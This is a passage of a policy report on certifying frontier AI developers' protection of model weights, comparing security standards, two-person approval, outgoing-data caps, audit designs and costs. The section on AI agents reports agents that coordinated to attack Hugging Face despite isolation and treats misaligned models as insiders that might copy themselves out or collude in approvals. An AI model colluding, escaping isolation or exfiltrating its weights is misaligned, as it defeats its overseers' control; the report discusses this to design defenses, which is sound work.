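Stopping a theft halfway is also worth much more for model weights than for a contractor's drawings. A spy can use a tenth of the drawings, but a tenth of the weights probably won't run. The files can take up terabytes, which gives the developer some time to notice the theft before the thief has the whole set and there is little left to protect.

Keeping weights in one place is often inconvenient for researchers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. If the remark is accurate, those developers were missing a measure that RAND puts at SL2.

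### Eight measures compared

The marks in the table are a judgment about what each standard would require if a developer treated its model weights as protected information, since none of the three was written for weights. "Required" means the standard includes the measure or something close to it, and "partly" means it includes a weaker or related one. SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171, so its column covers the requirements of both.

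| Measure | SP 800-171 | SP 800-172 | FedRAMP High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Partly | Partly | Required |
| Limits on who can read the weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval by two people | Partly | Required | Partly |
| Limits on outgoing data | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Hardware-protected computation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Insider vetting | Partly | Required | Partly |
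| Physical security | Required | Required | Required |
| Adversarial testing | Partly | Required | Required |

The SP 800-172 column makes CMMC look stronger than it is. The Pentagon adopted only part of that standard for Level 3. It left out two-person approval and enhanced staff screening, so a contractor could hold a Level 3 certificate without either. Both defend against insiders, whom RAND's experts considered a significant source of risk.

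The SP 800-171 requirement in the first row is for an inventory of a company's systems, which would list a server without recording that it held a copy of the weights. FedRAMP High requires a provider to document where it stores specified information, which is much closer to what a developer needs.

"Required" can also mean very different amounts of protection. All three standards require a company to restrict entry to its buildings and escort visitors. Thiergart and colleagues would also put everything connected to the weights in rooms built like those where intelligence agencies handle secrets. These rooms would have double-door entrances, radio shielding and normally no windows. Nobody could use a wireless device inside, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times.

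None of the standards in the table includes hardware-protected computation. They require encryption for stored data and data in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. "Confidential computing" uses special hardware to keep that data hidden even from the rest of the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a sensible next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

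A certificate could not easily require full hardware protection for model weights today. Thiergart and colleagues found that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor, and that makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Developers would have to press chip companies for better designs years in advance.

### Two people for every copy

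SP 800-171 requires a company to limit access to authorized users and to divide duties so that, for example, the person who grants access does not also review the logs. This makes misuse easier to detect. But an engineer with permission to copy a model's weights to a new cluster can still steal them alone.

With dual authorization, the system does not copy the weights until a second authorized person approves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. At least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

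Suppose 40 people can copy the weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 33 percent. The chance that at least two are willing, and so could approve each other's theft under a two-person rule, is about 6 percent.

| People with access | Chance of at least one willing thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
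| 40 | 33 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 0.4 percent |

These percentages are invented. The assumption of independence also overstates the control's effectiveness, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may ask that person to help recruit another. An outsider could also take over two people's accounts, or an honest colleague could approve a request without checking it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

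Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens or so. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software for using the weights would ease this disagreement, because a researcher who can run experiments through it doesn't need permission to copy the files.

Adding dual authorization to CMMC or FedRAMP would not be enough by itself, because NIST's control lets each organization choose which actions need two approvals. A developer could comply by requiring two approvals for deleting backups but not for copying weights. A standard for AI developers would have to specify which actions the control covers.

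### A limit on outgoing data

All three standards require some control over the data that leaves a network. SP 800-53 also has a control that requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data and to test its defenses. NIST does not prescribe a method, but it mentions monitoring traffic for unusual volumes and looking for hidden messages. These methods work only if the software or the staff detect the theft.

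Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how much data can leave a "weight enclave" each second. The enclave is an isolated part of the network, in a single building, where the weights are kept. The limit works even if nobody notices the thief, but it relies on the weights being much larger than the output that legitimate users need.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the developer wants the theft of a full copy to take at least a year. The developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 32 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is enough for about 8,000 tokens a second, or 160 conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

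That limit would be workable for a small research group but not for a laboratory running thousands of AI agents. If the developer accepted a month instead of a year, the enclave could support about 1,900 conversations. Larger models allow a looser cap, so an enclave holding ten terabytes of weights could support ten times as many conversations in either case.

A public service is much harder to keep under an output cap. With 100,000 conversations at once, the output would be about 20 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over all of it could remove a terabyte in about 14 hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work, and both groups could be right about different uses of the same model.

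The draft suggests that a developer could save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, combining results inside the enclave, or moving data-heavy systems into it. But the draft's network has no outside connections and supports only training and the developer's internal use. If the developer also sells the model to the public, it needs another copy elsewhere, with weaker protection, to serve those customers. The strictest rules would therefore work best for a model the developer hasn't released.

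They could also make it harder to train the model. Companies may want to train across several sites, which involves moving large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, any data above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and have asked for other ideas.

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The vetting, the guards and the two-approval rule have to prevent that.

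### AI agents inside the boundary

Existing standards are designed for networks where most trusted users are people. AI developers now also have agents that write code and run experiments on their networks. SP 800-171's access limits apply to users and to programs acting for them, so an assessor can ask what an agent can reach. But companies can't screen agents with criminal background checks or deter them with the threat of prosecution.

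The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. An assessor should therefore ask for a test of the isolation as well as a diagram of it.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat, because they think defenses against spies overlap substantially with those needed against such models. For example, a model runs inside the weight enclave and only its output leaves, so the cap on outgoing data also limits how quickly the model could send out a copy of itself.

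The draft also separates the model from the experiments it designs. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run in the enclave, where interactive programming is banned. Agents' experiments run elsewhere, in confined environments with few privileges, and their code doesn't need a full human review first. This is a reasonable compromise, since reviewing everything by hand would remove much of the benefit of automated research, but the confinement has to hold against code that no person has read.

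Dual authorization also needs adjustment. If agents can approve requests, two copies of the same model might approve each other's, and a flaw that led one to make a bad decision would probably affect the other. The draft's requirement for a specially vetted custodian would prevent this if the custodian reads the agent's requests.

### What present certificates cover

Some AI companies already hold security certificates, but these may not cover the places from which a thief would try to steal weights. The AI search company Perplexity, for example, has a FedRAMP certificate at Class C, the old Moderate level, which is below the High level that RAND lists among the measures for SL4.

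FedRAMP certifies a cloud service that agencies use, which corresponds to the public service among RAND's five settings. If a company runs its own model for an agency, the servers answering the agency's questions hold both federal data and a copy of the weights, so they belong inside the boundary. A training cluster that never handles federal data or affects the service could normally stay outside. If the company passes questions to another developer's model, the weights are on that developer's servers, and the seller's certificate is little evidence of how well they are protected.

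Commercial SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates raise the same problem, because the company being assessed decides whether they cover all of it or just one product. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the controls over a system that the company has described. For ISO 27001, the company defines the scope of its security program, and an outside body certifies what falls within it.

Before reading the auditor's conclusion, a customer who cares about weight security should therefore check whether the system description or statement of scope includes the training clusters, the storage that holds finished weights, and the machines researchers use.

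## How could a certification scheme for AI developers be built?

Because there are only about a dozen frontier developers to check, a government could send a large team to each one every year, choose the assessors itself, and have experts try to steal the weights. It can't check tens of thousands of defense contractors this thoroughly. CMMC, DIBCAC, FedRAMP 20x and recent proposals for AI audits each offer part of such a scheme, though none would work unchanged.

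### Four possible designs

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on two computing clusters, one for training and one for serving customers.

If the government copied CMMC Level 2, it would adopt a fixed list of requirements, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3. The developer would hire an authorized private firm to check both clusters, and a pass would mean much the same for every developer. But the developer would pick and pay its assessor, and the list could take years to change. The accreditor would also find it harder to expel an assessment firm than the Cyber AB does, which oversees more than 110 and can expel one without much disruption. If an AI accreditor had only three, expelling one could cost it a third of its fees and leave four developers looking for a new assessor.

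Government assessors, modeled on DIBCAC, would prevent developers from choosing who inspects them. They could also use secret intelligence about foreign attackers, to which AI developers have less access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, officials might use inspections to pressure a company they are in a dispute with, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic, or be lenient with a company whose model they badly want. Both risks would be smaller if the inspectors worked outside the departments that buy AI.

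A central office modeled on FedRAMP 20x would rely on automated evidence. Software at both clusters might report how many accounts can read the weights and how much data leaves each hour. A private assessor would check that the reports were accurate, and the office would decide whether to certify the developer. The developer could send these reports safely through a data diode, a one-way connection that Brundage and colleagues suggest for monitoring. It lets a small, agreed amount of information out but no commands in. The office would notice some failures within days. It would have to add a minimum level of security, because 20x doesn't set one.

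In the fourth design, accredited private auditors examine a developer more deeply when the public needs more confidence. The government might set only the maximum risk allowed and let private bodies work out how to check that developers stay below it. California's planned verification organizations are a voluntary step in this direction.

| | Private assessors (CMMC Level 2) | Government assessors (DIBCAC) | Central office (FedRAMP 20x) | Graded private audits |
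|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed list | Fixed list | Outcomes, with measures the developer chooses | Developer's claims, the law and best practice |
| Who decides | The private assessor | Government staff | The office, using an assessor's findings | Accredited auditors |
| Who pays | Developer | Taxpayers | Developer pays the assessor | Someone other than the developer at the higher levels |
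| Who sees the secrets | The assessor | The government | The assessor, the office and customers | Auditors, and sometimes a regulator |
| Speed | Every three years | As often as staff numbers allow | Days to months | Weeks for the lowest level, continuous for the highest |
| Penalty for failing | Lost contracts | Lost contracts | Lost certificate | Depends on the law and on customers |

### How sure the auditor is

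AVERI, a nonprofit institute, and its co-authors wrote the most detailed proposal for graded audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but is mainly a think tank.

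In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own loose estimates, and they assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set dates for the upper levels.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an outside connection, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
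| AAL-2 | Months | Detailed security documents, samples of logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision they ask about | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
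| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 would be close to useless for checking weight security, because an auditor who sends questions to a model can learn whether it helps people build weapons, but not who can copy its files. At AAL-2, auditors could read the unredacted security plan, ask for a sample of access logs and interview the engineers who move the weights. They might still miss someone carrying the weights out of a data center on a USB stick, which the paper gives as an example of a small action that is hard to detect.

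An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how secure the company is. An auditor could be very confident that a developer's security is poor. A useful certificate would therefore need two ratings, one for the attackers the developer can withstand and one for how thoroughly someone has checked. A customer would learn much more from "SL3, checked at AAL-2" than from either rating alone.

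### What the first embedded assessors can see

AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices, which gives some idea of how an audit would go if the developer set its terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work concerns how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch misbehavior, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four assignments the article describes covers the theft of model weights.

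The terms are more restrictive than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

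OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes some protection against abuse of these powers. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

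These limits would be more harmful in an audit of weight security. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every copy of its weights, but tired night-shift staff routinely approve requests without reading them. The logs would still show two approvals each time. An assessor would probably learn of the problem only from an engineer who felt free to talk, or from messages between colleagues.

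A certification law should therefore set the terms of access so that assessors don't have to negotiate them. If a developer refused a request without a good reason, the assessor could mark that requirement as failed. Brundage and colleagues recommend this rule, which financial auditors already follow in some form. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

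### The arithmetic of a dozen developers

CMMC's scale made fees and the number of assessors central to the debate. A rough calculation suggests that both would matter much less for AI developers.

The Pentagon expected 76,000 firms to need certification, which would take about 25,300 CMMC assessments a year. On Summit 7's assumptions, each assessment takes about 25 assessor-days, including the quality review, if a month has 20 working days. The Pentagon's estimated fee of $31,000 would then come to $1,240 per assessor-day.

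For AI, we assume that 12 developers each need a full assessment every year. We also assume that each assessment takes ten assessors 60 working days, and that they charge $3,000 a day because their skills are rarer.

| | CMMC Level 2 at full scale | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments a year | About 25,300 | 12 |
| Assessor-days for each | 25 | 600 |
| Full-time assessors needed | About 2,600 | 30 |
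| Fee for each | $31,000 | $1.8 million |
| Total fees a year | About $785 million | $21.6 million |

Six hundred person-days is a reasonable assumption. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 480 person-days, on a much narrower set of questions. The resulting fee is also in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-2.

A $1.8 million fee is 0.36 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and 0.036 percent for one with $5 billion in revenue. CMMC's much smaller fee is 3.1 percent of annual revenue for a machine shop with sales of $1 million.

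The assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If each assessment took ten times as long and cost $5,000 a day, the fee would be $30 million, or 0.6 percent of revenue for the larger company, and the scheme would need 300 assessors, about a ninth as many as CMMC.

### Thirty people who are hard to find

It may still be hard to find 30 people who understand both AI clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, have no stake in the companies they judge, and can get security clearances.

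A reasonable pool of candidates can shrink quickly, as some invented figures show. Suppose 600 people have the skills. If two-thirds of them work for a developer or own shares in one, 200 remain. If half of those want the job, and half of the volunteers get a clearance in time, the scheme has 50 candidates, which is enough for 30 posts but far too few for 300.

There are ways to enlarge the pool of assessors. Much of model-weight security is ordinary computer and physical security, which many penetration testers already know well. If only three people on each team of ten had to be AI specialists, the whole scheme would need nine in total. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies take on narrow technical tasks, but would require the lead auditor to hold no shares in the developer.

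Clearances could be slower to fix. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which drew on interviews and surveys with 105 organizations, found that the government's process for reviewing a company's foreign ownership and limiting the risks commonly takes 40 weeks or more. A developer might build a new best model and then surpass it while an assessment firm with foreign investors was still waiting. The government would have to start clearing assessors well before the first certificates were due. It could also clear only the few people who need secret intelligence to design the test attacks, and let the rest check access lists and doors without clearances.

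The usual test of financial independence works poorly with so few clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence often becomes a concern once one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If one firm assessed all 12 developers for equal fees, each would provide 8.3 percent. If two firms assessed six each, every developer would provide 16.7 percent of its assessor's fees. Unless the firms had plenty of other work, the test would therefore favor using one firm over two.

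A common fund would avoid this problem. Each developer would pay into it, and a public body would use the money to hire and assign assessors. This resembles the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, and it should be fairly simple to run with only 12 wealthy developers. The body could put private specialists and government testers on the same team, so that the result would not depend on a developer's money or one department's interests.

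### Would the assessors make theft easier?

A complete assessment would describe where the weights are, who can reach them and which defenses are weakest, so a spy might try to steal the assessor's file first. This is a serious objection to keeping detailed reports outside the developer's premises.

Assessors can do most of their work without taking a copy of the weights, since they don't need one to test the controls around them. Similarly, the Cyber AB expects CMMC assessors to encounter no controlled unclassified information (CUI) in most assessments. An AI developer could have assessors read documents on its premises, on monitored computers it supplies. The assessors would leave with their conclusions, and the evidence would stay with the developer, with digital fingerprints to reveal any later changes.

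Assessors would still remember what they saw after they left. Dividing the work among them would limit what any one of them could reveal, but it could also hide a weakness that involves more than one part of the system. One assessor might approve the building's locks and another the network, without either noticing that a technician with a key can plug into an unmonitored port. At least the lead assessor needs to see the whole system, and should be screened as carefully as the employees who can copy the model weights.

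The extra risk seems worth taking if the team is small. Ten more people would know the defenses, but they would independently search for weaknesses that the developer's own staff may have missed.

### Keeping the standard and the certificate honest

Any list of requirements for AI companies will quickly become outdated. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Companies interviewed by MITRE complained of a "checklist mentality" at the agency that clears firms for secret work, so the problem isn't limited to new technology.

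A law could set a goal, such as preventing a criminal group with inside help from copying a complete set of model weights, and leave the methods to a body that can change them quickly. The methods might initially include dual authorization and a cap on outgoing data, with others added as attackers adapt. Every assessment should include an attempted theft by a skilled team, because the team can try attacks that the requirements don't anticipate. The disadvantage is that developers would be less certain about what they must build, and some would reasonably resent this because a new data center takes years to plan.

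The certificate could also make people too confident in a developer's security. A government official who sees "certified" may assume that the weights are safe from foreign spies when the developer has only met SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. The simplest remedy is to print "Not assessed against leading state intelligence services" on the certificate. The certificate should also lapse when its assumptions stop being true, for example when the developer moves its weights to a cluster the assessors haven't seen.

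### Small companies and foreign ones

Because much of the cost is fixed, certification could protect large developers from competition. A $1.8 million fee is trivial for a company that earns billions, but it is 18 percent of revenue for a startup earning $10 million, and the startup must also pay to build the required defenses.

The state laws avoid this by exempting smaller companies from their main duties. This works poorly for weight security, because a thief cares about what a model can do, not its developer's sales, and some companies training advanced models have little interest in selling them yet. A better threshold would depend on the model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The common fund would pay part of the assessment for companies that earn little, but the startup would still have to pay for its defenses. If it can't, there is a good case for not letting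 it hold weights that a hostile state would want.

A national scheme would also miss developers abroad. If a Chinese company trained an equally capable model and protected it badly or published the weights, American certification would not help. This limits the scheme's benefits, but there would still be a case for it while American models are ahead, because protecting their weights denies thieves something they can't get elsewhere.

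Other governments could recognize the same certificate, which would save developers from repeated assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint members of the oversight board. That could work among allies, but China and the United States seem less likely to let each other's assessors examine their best developers' defenses. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level, AAL-4, partly for agreements of that kind and don't consider that level feasible yet.

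### What could an uncertified developer lose?

Several groups could put pressure on an uncertified AI developer, but most of them have reasons not to.

| Who | What they could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Permission to train or release a model | They need a new law, and the White House rejected licensing in June 2026 |
| Government buyers | Contracts | The developer can turn down the work |
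| Data center owners | Computing power | They would lose a large customer, and some developers own their data centers |
| Insurers | Coverage, or a lower price | Their policies may not cover harm to the public from stolen weights |
| Business customers | Sales | They care more about their own data than about the weights |

Customers can keep requiring certification even when the government doesn't, as some prime contractors have done with CMMC. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements. But 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their prime contractors about the pause, so many of the requirements may remain in place through inertia. The prime contractors also expect the Pentagon to bring back some kind of check, while AI companies' customers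 have no such expectation.

Insurers might do more to check AI developers' security. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require AI companies that sell to them to carry explicit coverage for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for the damage from stolen model weights would want to know how well the developer guards them. But insurers would find such a theft very hard to price, because it may never have happened before and the damage could exceed any policy.

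Only a statutory duty is therefore likely to reach every developer. If a developer's cluster fails its assessment, the regulator could forbid the developer to put new weights on it until assessors confirm the repairs, while letting the company keep serving customers with its existing models. This would hurt a company racing to release its next model, but wouldn't cut off hospitals or government agencies that depend on the current one. A regulator is more likely to impose a penalty if it can accept the consequences, as FedRAMP's reluctance to reject Microsoft's GCC High suggests.

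### Replacing the False Claims Act

A law for AI developers could copy the False Claims Act's penalties for lying and its rewards for insiders who report it, but apply whether or not a developer has a government contract.

The scheme would start by requiring a senior official to sign a statement each year that the developer still meets its certified level. If the statement were knowingly or recklessly false, the developer would pay a penalty set as a share of its revenue. At 1 percent, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would owe $50 million, compared with the $1 million maximum for a first violation of the current state laws.

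Larger penalties would also give whistleblowers more reason to come forward. MORSECORP's head of security received 18.5 percent of the company's settlement. At that rate, a whistleblower would receive $185,000 from a $1 million penalty, which may not persuade an engineer at a leading AI company to risk a career and valuable stock. A $50 million penalty would yield more than $9 million. A reward that large would attract some weak or opportunistic claims, so the government should keep the power to dismiss them. It should also keep the power to investigate in secret, so that attackers don't learn of a possible weakness from the accusation.

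States can already sue AI companies without being their customers. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". But suing after an incident is a poor substitute for requiring companies to tell the truth beforehand, especially when a theft of weights may never become public.

Assessors should face penalties too. A firm that knowingly passes a developer with inadequate security should lose its accreditation. It should not be liable for all the harm from a later theft, because no assessment firm could pay and careful firms might refuse the riskiest clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, as long as someone can still be held liable.

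### How much could safely become public?

The public could learn a good deal without getting a guide to stealing the weights. A notice for an imaginary developer might read:

> The security level is SL3, checked at AAL-2. The assessment ran from March to May 2027 and covered every site holding weights for the company's three most capable models. There were four attempted thefts, and none succeeded. No access was refused. The common fund paid for the assessment.

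None of this would help an attacker much. Network diagrams, the names of people who can copy the weights, alarm thresholds and any unfixed weaknesses should stay secret, though the regulator and the company's board could see the full report. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, which would stop a company from publishing only the flattering parts.

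GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. That makes sense for research on how models behave, but for weight security, a short notice and occasional statistics across all the developers would usually be safer. With only 12 companies, though, even the statistics might identify one of them.

Failures are harder to publish than passes, because announcing that a developer has failed would invite attacks. But failures wouldn't stay secret for long. If 11 of 12 developers announced that they had passed, everyone would guess that the twelfth had failed.

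The regulator could instead publish every result, good or bad, six months after the assessment ended, and keep the assessment dates confidential until then. Outsiders could then infer little from a missing notice, and a developer that failed would have time to fix the problem. Government agencies that use the models would need to know sooner, so the regulator could tell them in confidence as soon as it had the result.
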